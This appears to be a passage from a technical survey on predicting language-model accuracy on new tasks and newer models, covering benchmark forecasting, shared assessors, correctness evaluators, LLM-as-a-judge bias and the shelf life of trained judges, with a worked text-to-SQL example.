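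Even a predictor that uses difficulty ratings needs source tasks that cover the target tasks. Between familiar tasks and held-out benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for the reasoning models and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover, and to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models, which still answered a good share of level-5 questions correctly. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need higher levels, as Zhou and colleagues propose, to separate what these models can and can't do.

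### Forecasts without any questions

A model can forecast a benchmark score from a written description of the benchmark, without seeing any of its questions. On PRECOG, a collection of such descriptions and scores by Park and colleagues (whose study is also titled *Look Before You Leap*), GPT-5 was off by about 15 points, compared with 23 for always guessing the mean. That baseline is fairly demanding because the mean comes from the test scores themselves, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. On two metrics that vary little, precision and the word-overlap score ROUGE, GPT-5 sometimes did worse than guessing the metric's average.

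The main danger in such a test is that the forecaster can get the answer from the description or from its training data. Park and colleagues checked 30 of the edited descriptions and found no dataset names or results left in them. Many of the 1,523 scores published after GPT-5's training data ended were for older datasets, so that data may have included similar results. But GPT-5's error was almost the same for newly introduced datasets (15.1 points) as for established ones (14.7).

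Web search made leaks much more likely. With GPT-5's built-in search, about 70% of the papers that contained the answers became identifiable. Park and colleagues replaced it with a search tool that blocked those papers, and the error fell slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points. They also collected 79 results from papers released over 19 days in September 2025 and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines could index the papers. They allowed ordinary web search but discarded any forecast where the search found the source paper. The error was again 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the mean.

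Each GPT-5 forecast also came with a confidence level. When Park and colleagues kept only the most confident forecasts of accuracy, the error fell to 9.9 points, about the same as the error from estimating accuracy by marking 13 to 16 answers. In the September test, the 23 forecasts with confidence above 50% were off by 9.3 points on average. A team planning a benchmark could use such forecasts to distinguish a task where the model will score around 45% from one where it will score around 80%, but not to choose between two similar models.

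### Two models, one set of features

A question has the same features whichever model answers it, so any difference between the forecasts for two models must come from their past results. In the preprint's tests, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 70% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B answered 68% correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that very large models tend to be stronger on the knowledge scales, and reasoning models on logic and quantities. These two models would probably score very differently on a target full of obscure facts, and the questions alone could not show which would do better.

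Zhou and colleagues summarize each model's past results as an *ability* on every scale, defined as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. One of their formulas subtracts each demand $d_i$ from the matching ability $a_i$, converts the difference into a probability with $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities.

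Suppose a question demands level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge. Model A has abilities of 5 in reasoning and 3 in knowledge, and model B has the reverse. Leaving guessing aside, the forecasts are

$$\sqrt{\sigma(5-4)\,\sigma(3-2)}=0.73\quad\text{for A},\qquad \sqrt{\sigma(3-4)\,\sigma(5-2)}=0.51\quad\text{for B}.$$

The demands are identical, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from the abilities. Such formulas are easy to interpret but less accurate than the forests. The best version for ranking had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 10.6 points, even though the abilities came from the same collection of questions.

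Measuring a new model's abilities this way means running it on the whole collection, or on a reduced set of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same profile. Assessors shared across models are meant to reduce this work. One way to avoid it is to use what a language model already knows about the systems. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate different systems' scores on a benchmark before seeing any marked answers. When both the systems and the benchmarks predated the end of Claude's training data, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems. On eight newer benchmarks, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than their release dates did. Overall, the advance estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on four to eight marked answers.

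## Transfer to models the evaluator has not seen

A new model can change how often answers at a given confidence are correct, while a new dataset may change only the mix of confidences. Suppose an older text-to-SQL model is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and a new model is right only 65% of the time at the same confidence. If a company moves the older model to a new dataset, the 85% may still hold, in which case the evaluator only has to account for the different mix of confidences. If the company switches to the new model, an evaluator trained on the older one will overestimate accuracy by 20 points on queries with 0.9 confidence, even if the questions stay the same.

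An assessor receives the same input whichever model answers, so the difference between two models is entirely concept shift. Probes have a more basic problem, because hidden states differ in length between models and the same position in the vector means different things. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fitting a separate linear map for each source model, from its hidden states to a common space. Fitting each map requires marked answers from that model.

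Most methods therefore also give the evaluator a description $c_M$ of the new model, so the estimate becomes $g(\phi(M,T),c_M)$. This description nearly always comes from grading some of the new model's answers. For example, Xia and colleagues (2020) predicted a new system's remaining scores from a few of its own results and other systems' records. Their predictions became more accurate with each additional result from the new system.

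### MetaEvaluator

In MetaEvaluator, the description is a list of 512 numbers called a *context vector*. The other input measures how far the target data lies from the model's training data. Pham and colleagues run the model on both datasets, collect its internal representations, and calculate three distances between the two sets of representations. The Fréchet distance compares their averages and spreads, the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to unusual examples, and the sliced Wasserstein distance compares the sets along many directions.

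A small neural network, shared by all the models, estimates accuracy from the distances and the context vector. Training alternates between two stages. The developers first hold the network fixed and adjust each reference model's context vector to reduce the error on labelled datasets. They then hold the context vectors fixed and adjust the network. For a new model, they fit only the context vector, in about three adjustment steps.

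A simplified version of the method, with one distance $d$ and one number $c$ per model, shows how the estimate for a new model depends on the reference models. Suppose the reference models typically lose 10 points of accuracy per unit of distance, so the shared rule for accuracy is $a=c-10d$. The new model scores 82% on labelled data at distance 1 and 68% at distance 2. The best-fitting $c$ is 90, which gives an estimate of 60% for a target at distance 3. The new model's own scores fall by 14 points per unit, and continuing that trend would give 54%. The estimate is higher because its slope comes from the reference models. The real method has 512 numbers per model, so it can adjust much more than the starting level.

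Keeping the adjustable part small seems to reduce error. Pham and colleagues got an average error of 11.6 points when they adjusted the whole network for each new model, 8.5 when they adjusted only its final layer, and 3.3 when they adjusted only the context vector.

The main text-to-SQL comparison covers five open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters that were not in the reference pool. A separate test covers models that the evaluator can observe only through their text, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In that test, BERT, a small language model, converts the outputs into the representations used to calculate the distances.

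| Access to the new model | MetaEvaluator's error (points) | Best baseline | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | 3.7 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
| Text only | 4.7 | 10.9 | 17.9 |

At a true accuracy of 70%, labelling about 100 examples would give an error of 3.7 points, and labelling about 14 would give an error of 9.6. With text-only access, the equivalent numbers of labels are about 60 and 11. The most informative baseline averages the new model's accuracy on the labelled datasets closest to the target. It uses the same distances but has an error of 9.7 points, so most of the improvement apparently comes from what the network learned from other models.

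Some of these results are surprisingly regular. Every method's error varies by less than a point across the five open models, although the largest has about 35 times as many parameters as the smallest. The two baselines that average nearby datasets also have the same errors on text-to-SQL as on a separate set of image classifiers, 10.18 and 9.74 points. The regularity may be a coincidence, but it makes replication on other benchmarks especially desirable.

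### What MetaEvaluator needs

Pham and colleagues fit every context vector on the same labelled split, and warn that a different split would put the vector outside the range the network has learned to interpret. A company therefore couldn't use just any labelled SQL questions to fit the vector for its new model. They report that each new model takes one to two minutes in total on four consumer graphics cards. This probably excludes the time the model takes to answer the labelled questions, which they sample in sets of 10,000. Answering one set in two minutes would require more than 80 queries a second.

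The method also measures distance from the model's training data, which the developers of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have not published. Pham and colleagues must have used another dataset in the text-only test, but they don't specify which. A user could measure the target's distance from a labelled SQL dataset instead, but the result would depend on which dataset they chose.

Another requirement is a very large training corpus. Pham and colleagues used GPT-5 to help build databases and generated 3.4 million questions with matching queries, at a projected cost of about \$490. They drew 30,000 overlapping datasets from their text and image corpora to imitate many kinds of shift. This avoids the shortage of datasets that limited Fu and colleagues, but it works only if the synthetic shifts resemble real ones. The generated questions were made to resemble some of the test data,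 since they include the kind of noise found in BIRD, one of the target benchmarks. When the training corpus covered a quarter or less of the usual range, the error rose from 3.1 to 6.8 points.

The choice of reference models matters about as much. The error was 3.1 points when the reference pool included at least three quarters of the test architectures, and 7.5 points when it included less than a quarter. The larger error is still lower than the best baseline's, but it is only about what an evaluator would get from labeling 24 examples. A company should therefore check whether the pool contains models related to its new one before relying on the headline figure.

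### A hundred reference questions

An evaluator can also use the marked answers directly, without fitting a vector to them. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes each model by its results on 100 reference questions, recorded as a list of ones and zeros. A single assessor, shared across models, takes this list and features of a new question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In many of their experiments, the features are the similarities between the new question and each reference question. The assessor can then learn that a model which solved the most similar reference questions will probably solve the new one too.

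The study compared a shared assessor, trained on the results of several models, with assessors trained for one model only. On the larger collection, which has 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets, a model-specific assessor needed the new model's answers to about 26,000 questions. The shared assessor learned from ten older OpenAI models, two of which were used to choose its settings, and then predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4. On a smaller collection, the new models were versions of Claude and Llama, and the shared assessor had learned from other companies' models.

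When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the model-specific assessors always had a higher AUROC than the shared assessor. The gap was generally small, even though the shared assessor used only 100 of the new model's answers instead of 26,000. The shared assessor also usually did at least as well as two simpler methods, so combining their two kinds of information was useful. One method learned only from the new model's 100 answers, and the other pooled the older models' results and ignored the new model.

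This advantage didn't hold for new kinds of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues held out whole groups of datasets in seven ways, for example by testing on arithmetic after training on everything else. Performance was generally much lower, and no method was consistently best. In four of the seven cases, at least one of the simpler methods beat the shared assessor. Sometimes an assessor trained on 100 of the new model's answers beat one trained on its full set of answers, which suggests that the assessor with more training data had learned patterns specific to the source data.

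Randomly chosen reference questions did about as well as those the researchers selected using clustering, factor analysis or a statistical model of question difficulty. A user can therefore mark any reasonably varied sample.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the poor results on new datasets may reflect an inherent limit on how predictable language models are. The features explain at least part of the problem, because their assessors used text embeddings, which transferred much worse than demand ratings in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A shared assessor that combined demand ratings with a new model's reference results might do better on both kinds of shift, but neither study tested one. The 2024 study measured only AUROC, not the error of dataset-level estimates.

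### Evaluators that read the answers

Unlike an assessor, which has to guess how a new model will respond, an evaluator can read the response and check it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The evaluator sees the question, the model's name and full response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. They compared this shared evaluator with versions of Qwen3-8B each trained on a single model's answers, and with each model's probability of saying "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

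The table covers transfer to new models and to a new dataset. The new models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, were tested on a familiar benchmark, MMLU. The new dataset is TriviaQA.

| Test | Evaluator | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini on MMLU | Phi-3-mini's own confidence | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| | Trained on Phi-3-mini's answers | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| | Shared, without Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 1.7 |
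| Qwen3-32B on MMLU | Qwen3-32B's own confidence | 0.86 | 7.4 |
| | Trained on Qwen3-32B's answers | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| | Shared, without Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA | Models' own confidence | 0.84 | 15.5 |
| | Trained on TriviaQA | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| | Shared, trained on MMLU | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| | Shared, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.90 | 3.1 |

The shared evaluator did about as well on the new models as evaluators trained on those models' own answers. Given its calibration errors, its estimates of their MMLU accuracy would be off by at most 1.7 and 2.9 points. On the new dataset, it ranked answers just as well as an evaluator trained on that dataset, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues conclude that evaluators transfer more easily between models than between datasets, although they tested only two new models, on one benchmark.

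Recalibration with 5% of the TriviaQA data removed most of the calibration error. This helps with judging single answers, but not much with estimating accuracy on a whole dataset, because the 5% is roughly 700 marked answers. The share of those marked correct would by itself estimate a model's accuracy to within about 1.4 points on average.

The easy transfer between models makes sense if the evaluator mostly checks answers against what it knows. "Hartford" is the right answer to a question about Connecticut's capital whichever model wrote it. For an evaluator that knows the capital, a new model changes how often each answer appears but not the relation between answer and correctness, so concept shift becomes covariate shift.

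Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the input. Given only the question and the model's name, the shared evaluator was about 2 points more accurate than the model-specific ones, because different models tend to find the same questions hard. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised the shared evaluator's accuracy by 7 points and the model-specific evaluators' by only 4, so knowledge of the right answers transferred well. Then removing the model's name lowered the shared evaluator's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

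An evaluator, like a trained judge, can check an answer this way only if it knows enough about the question. Qwen3-8B may know the answers to most MMLU questions that Qwen3-32B gets right. On questions that only a much stronger model can solve, Qwen3-8B would have to rely on the wording of the answer and on how older models usually did. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a shared evaluator may have less of an advantage on such questions.

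### From weaker models to stronger ones

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, directly tested what happens when the new models are stronger than any in the source. They predict a new model's score on the whole target benchmark after the user marks its answers to 10% of the questions. This is easier than label-free estimation because the user has those marks and earlier models have already answered every target question.

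The experiments used open models' results on seven benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard, with 30 source models at a time. In the ordinary test, source and new models covered the same range of ability. In the harder tests, the source models came from the weakest 70% or 50% of models, and the new models were the strongest 30%.

| Method | Same range of ability (error in points) | Weakest 70% to strongest 30% | Weakest 50% to strongest 30% |
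|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ (selected questions and regression) | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Search++ (best of 10,000 question sets and regression) | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| AnchorPoints (representative questions, weighted average) | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| gp-IRT (estimated abilities and difficulties) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AIPW (random sample with a correction) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

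The method that was best on models of similar strength was among the worst on stronger models. Every method except AIPW did worse than marking a random 10% of the questions and averaging the scores, and AIPW's advantage over the random sample was within the margin of error. The regression methods also lost much of their ability to rank the new models. When the source models were the weakest half, mRMR++'s rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.95 to 0.65, while the random sample's stayed at about 0.88.

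Such a regression can fail when the new models are stronger than the source models. Suppose the source models get between three and seven of ten selected questions right and score from 35% to 55% on the full benchmark. The fitted regression then predicts 20% plus 5 points for each right answer. Two new models with true scores of 75% and 90% may both get all ten questions right, and both would then receive an estimate of 70%. The ten questions are too easy to tell these two models apart, though they worked well for the weaker source models. Bowyer and colleagues found that estimates were too low for the best models and too high for the worst even when the source and new models overlapped in ability.

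AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) uses the older models more cautiously. It first fits a regression that predicts the new model's result on each question from the older models' results on it, using the $n$ marked questions as training data. If $N$ is the total number of questions, the estimate is

$$\hat a=\bar s+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)(\bar g_{\text{rest}}-\bar g_{\text{marked}}),$$

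where $\bar s$ is the new model's accuracy on the marked questions, and the two $\bar g$ terms are the average predictions for the unmarked and marked questions. Suppose the model gets 80% of 100 marked questions right, out of 1,000 in all. The predictions average 78% on the marked questions and 74% on the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy. The estimate is then $80-0.9\times4=76.4\%$. If the older models' results are useless for predicting the new one's, the regression gives nearly the same prediction everywhere, the correction is close to zero, and the user is left with the random sample.

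Unfamiliar model families were much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues held out all the models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, and used the other families as source models, mRMR++ had an error of 1.50 points, compared with 1.52 in the ordinary test. However, the source models still included some of similar strength to those held out. Zhang and colleagues split their models at random, so their new models were also not systematically stronger than the source models. With ten source models and 50 marked questions from GSM8K, their error was 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for a random sample.

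Predicting the accuracy of a model stronger than every source model is hard because the source models' results don't show which of the questions they all failed the new model will solve. Suppose every source model fails the same 300 of 1,000 questions. An evaluator that uses only these results can't distinguish between those 300 questions. A new model that solves the other 700 could have an accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%, so no estimate can guarantee an error below 15 points. A similar problem arises when the new model is weaker than every source model, but it matters less because developers usually have plenty of weak models to use as sources, and the models they most want to assess are often the strongest.

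Features of the questions could help separate those 300, but the evaluator would have to learn how the features relate to success at a level of ability it has never observed. The direction of the error isn't always predictable. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used more than 56,000 past results to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. They often predicted scores that were too high, and sometimes wrongly forecast sudden jumps in ability. Larger models were harder to predict. When they held out combinations of whole model families and whole tasks, the share of variation their predictor explained fell from 95% to 86%. Even then, the training data included the same families on other tasks, so Ye, Fu and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly interpolation.

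*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies how well a model's missing benchmark scores can be predicted from its other scores and those of other models, and finds that higher-scoring models were easier to predict. Predictions were also better when the source included a model with a very similar pattern of scores, or models released shortly before the new one. This importance of the source fits the results of Bowyer and colleagues, whose regression methods failed when the source contained no models as strong as the new ones. The text-to-SQL company should therefore keep adding recent, strong models to its source, even if it already has results from dozens of older ones.

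Weaker models can still provide useful information about relative risk. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) covers a different problem, predicting whether training a model on a particular dataset will make it misbehave. Three leading language models made the forecasts, first without past results and then with the outcomes for strictly weaker models trained on the same dataset. With those outcomes, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. However, a new dataset may have few or no such outcomes, and forecasts that rely on them then fall back towards the average rate of misbehaviour.

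## Trained judges facing new questions and newer models

A judge is a language model that reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". The share of answers it accepts estimates the evaluated model's accuracy. Other judges pick the better of two answers, and averaging their choices gives a win rate. Like the comparisons made by a panel of judges, a win rate can't be converted into an accuracy.

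A general model can be prompted to act as a judge, but a trained judge has also learned from marked examples. Xiao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned an evaluator on other models' graded answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects verdicts with written explanations, usually from a stronger model, keeps those that match the answer key, and trains the judge to reproduce them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer uses a right and a wrong verdict on the same case and trains the judge to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one.

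A reward model gives each answer a number instead of a written verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, which fits these numbers to recorded preferences. This method uses the formula that Xu and colleagues use for panels of judges, with every $\gamma_k$ equal to 1. Only differences between rewards matter in this formula, so a user can't read an average reward as an accuracy either.

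### How a judge's mistakes bias a score

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and the evaluated model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones, so the model's score is 66%. In general, if the judge accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of incorrect ones, a model with accuracy $a$ scores

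$$s\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel only when the model's accuracy is 75%. It overestimates weaker models and underestimates stronger ones, giving 42% to a model that is 20% accurate and 84% to one that is 90% accurate. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model, the bias can't change the models' order, because each extra point of accuracy adds 0.6 points to the score.

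Assuming fixed acceptance rates amounts to assuming label shift, as described in the first section. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) justifies this assumption by noting that users normally run the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. But the same judge's acceptance rates can still vary with the answers it judges. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues prompted 15 models to judge answers from 12 benchmarks. The judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers when the problems were harder, and a larger share of incorrect answers when a stronger model had written them, presumably because its mistakes were more convincing.

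The table shows how such changes could affect the score of a model that stays 60% accurate.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Harder questions | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| More convincing mistakes | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Both changes | 70% | 60% | 66% |

With both new questions and newer models, the score is the same as on the original task even though the judge can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so a stable score is not evidence that the judge still works.

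A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its acceptance rates differ between them. Suppose model A is 70% accurate and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones, which gives a score of 72%. Model B is only 60% accurate, but its mistakes are more convincing. The judge accepts 60% of them, along with 90% of its correct answers, so model B scores 78%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real swap on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but not the letter of its final answer.

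| Evaluated model | True accuracy | Judge's score | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% |

The acceptance rates come from a separate set of marked questions, so they don't reproduce the scores exactly. The judge reversed the order mostly because it rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, rejected exactly the same share and also reversed the order. Perhaps those answers contained too little reasoning to judge once Fiedler had removed the letter.

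On law questions, Gemma 3 was right only 33.4% of the time, but Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored it at 72.3%, mainly because it accepted most of the incorrect answers. Mistral Large was prompted rather than trained to judge, but a trained judge that accepted incorrect answers would inflate scores in the same way. A user who knows how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones can correct the score, but estimating these rates requires some answers marked right or wrong, ideally from each evaluated model.

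### The shelf life of a trained judge

A trained judge could be more sensitive to such changes than a prompted one if it has learned the habits of the models that wrote its training answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the answers and the questions separately, using MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2-7B solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems, while newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B solved 42% to 50%.

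Each test case pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by preferring one model's style. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, using explanations from GPT-4o. They never trained a judge on its own answers, and they tested the judges on weaker and stronger models' answers to the same questions.

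The study defines five measures, each a difference between two scores. In the table, $J_w$ is a judge trained on weaker models' answers and $J_s$ is one trained on stronger models' answers. The averages and ranges are in percentage points and are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix. Those scores cover all three judges on DeepScaleR and the two Mistral judges on MMLU-Pro.

| Measure | Difference | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
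|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $J_w$ on stronger models' answers, minus $J_w$ on weaker models' answers | −3.6 (−6.2 to −0.9) | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) |
| RefreshAdvantage | $J_s$ minus $J_w$, both on stronger models' answers | +4.1 (+0.3 to +7.6) | +2.7 (+1.3 to +4.4) |
| BackCompatibility | $J_s$ minus $J_w$, both on weaker models' answers | −1.1 (−3.3 to +2.1) | +0.7 (−0.2 to +1.4) |
| CompatibilityShift | $J_s$ on weaker models' answers, minus $J_s$ on stronger models' answers | −1.6 (−3.4 to +1.9) | −1.0 (−2.0 to −0.4) |
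| QuestionGen | Unseen questions minus questions seen in training, with new answers to both | −4.9 (−10.2 to +0.6) | −2.8 (−4.5 to −1.1) |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges struggle with newer models. But the same three judges did worse on the stronger models' DeepScaleR answers even before training, by an average of 3.5 points, so nearly all of the trained judges' 3.6-point drop could come from the answers being harder to judge.

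RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that training data go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining on stronger models' answers always helped. On DeepScaleR it added at most 2 points with SFT alone and 4 to 8 points with the other two recipes. (The paper's text credits the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the appendix gives 4.4 for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.)

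Training judges on weaker models' answers still made them much better at judging stronger models' answers. Mistral-24B scored 38.0% on stronger models' answers before training. Training with the combined recipe raised this to 65.2% when it used weaker models' answers and 71.1% when it used stronger models' answers. The retrained judges scored only slightly lower on the older models' answers, so a company could use one judge for both older and newer models.

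Singh and colleagues also tried giving the DPO judges further training on stronger models' answers instead of retraining them from scratch. They report that this almost removed the advantage of retraining for two of the three judges. The results in their appendix don't support this, because on unseen questions all three updated judges were still about 4 points behind the judges trained on stronger models' answers from the start.

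New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new models did, and the drop on new questions came from training. Before training, the judges scored almost the same on the DeepScaleR training questions and the unseen ones, with an average difference of 0.3 points. After training, they scored 4.9 points lower on the unseen ones. They had apparently learned something about the training problems, perhaps the answers, that didn't help with others. Mistral-24B, which was also the most accurate judge, had the largest drops, of 8 to 10 points.

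These results probably understate the effect of a new task, because the unseen questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. The study also measures choices between two answers, not estimates of accuracy. A judge, like a probe, can rank answers well and still give a poor estimate of accuracy.

### Trained judges and prompted models on new tasks

Training a judge clearly helps on data like its training data. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 judges on a stronger judge's preferences substantially increased their agreement with that judge on similar data. It is less clear whether a trained judge also beats a prompted general model on a new task.

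Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, compared GPT-4 with four trained judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM-7B had an accuracy of 82% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84%. On conversations with several turns, which none of the four judges had trained on, the judges scored 49% to 55% and GPT-4 scored 67%. The gap was wider on pairs where the wrong answer was better written, with the trained judges right on only 17% to 47%, worse than guessing, and GPT-4 on 64% to 77%. A much smaller classifier trained on JudgeLM's data did almost as well as JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test set, so Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task.

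Those judges were built on weak models, so judges built on later models might not fail in the same way. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test because it compares a trained judge with the model it was made from. In this test, 26 judges chose between a correct and an incorrect piece of code, repair or software test, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Trained to judge? | Average accuracy |
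|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No | 67.7% |
| RM-R1-32B, made from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 62.6% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Yes | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Yes, on code | 55.3% |

Training to judge lowered the R1-Distill model's score by 5 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contain too little code. That can't explain why AceCodeRM did poorly, because it was trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs. But GPT-4o wrote those programs, and the test answers came from stronger models that made subtler mistakes, so AceCodeRM may have been affected by the shift that Singh and colleagues studied.

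The text-to-SQL company should therefore compare any trained judge with a prompted general model on labelled SQL data before choosing one. It should also check the judge's accuracy separately for each model being evaluated. In the code-generation task, 12 judges averaged 79% accuracy on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this difference may arise because the two sets of pairs didn't cover the same problems.

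*RewardBench 2* gives more favourable evidence for training. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, and the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). It did far better than Gemini at recognising answers that stay on topic (98% against 81%) but worse in mathematics (78% against 90%). Most of the prompts were new, but the kinds of task were mostly familiar ones for reward models. Leading reward models also score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The older test offered only two answers, so guessing scored 50% there and scores 25% here, which means the drop doesn't measure failed transfer.

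Prompted judges are also less accurate on some kinds of task than others. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best small prompted judges were 92% to 97% accurate on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The gap between mathematics and general tasks varied by model family, from under 10% to almost 40%.

### Shortcuts that held-out data can miss

Trained judges can learn shortcuts just as probes do, and held-out examples from the same dataset may not reveal them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports an extreme case among judges that locate the step where an AI agent went wrong. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B each found the marked step in at least 310 of 311 held-out records. When the researchers changed the records without altering the faulty step, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, which had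 been right about half the time, lost only 4.5 points. The fine-tuned judges apparently relied on where the agent's written reasoning stopped.

Reward models for images and text show a similar weakness. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) trained them on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. One model scored 100% on its own dataset and 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing. The study attributes much of the drop to patterns in the text that predicted the preferred answer without the image.

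A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so consistent verdicts don't rule out such shortcuts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the trained judge M-Prometheus-3B was more consistent than the model it was made from, scoring 0.25 on a measure of inconsistency compared with 0.53, but it could still be relying on shortcuts.

Training on answers from more models may weaken shortcuts that rely on patterns specific to one model. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would complete its task, based on the agent's actions and the responses to them. The network compares each new run with a few labeled runs of the same task, so it still needs some labels. After training on one model's runs, its AUROC on other models' runs averaged 0.80. Training on two models' runs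 raised the average on the third to 0.84, close to the 0.87 it reached after training on all three.

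## Diagnosing failures on held-out labelled datasets

The shortcuts that judges and probes learn do little visible harm on data similar to the source data, so developers have to look for them on different data. They can do this before deployment by estimating the model's accuracy on some of their labelled datasets without using the labels, then comparing the estimates with the model's actual accuracy.

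Suppose the text-to-SQL company has twelve labelled SQL datasets, each with its own database. It can rehearse the real task in five steps:

1. Decide what will be new in actual use, such as the database, the subject area or the model.
2. Set aside every labelled record that belongs to one database, subject area or model.
3. Build the whole evaluator on the remaining records, including the scaling of features, the thresholds and the choice between methods.
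4. Run the finished evaluator on the set-aside questions without their labels, and write down its estimate.
5. Uncover the labels, record the error with its sign, and repeat with the next database, area or model.

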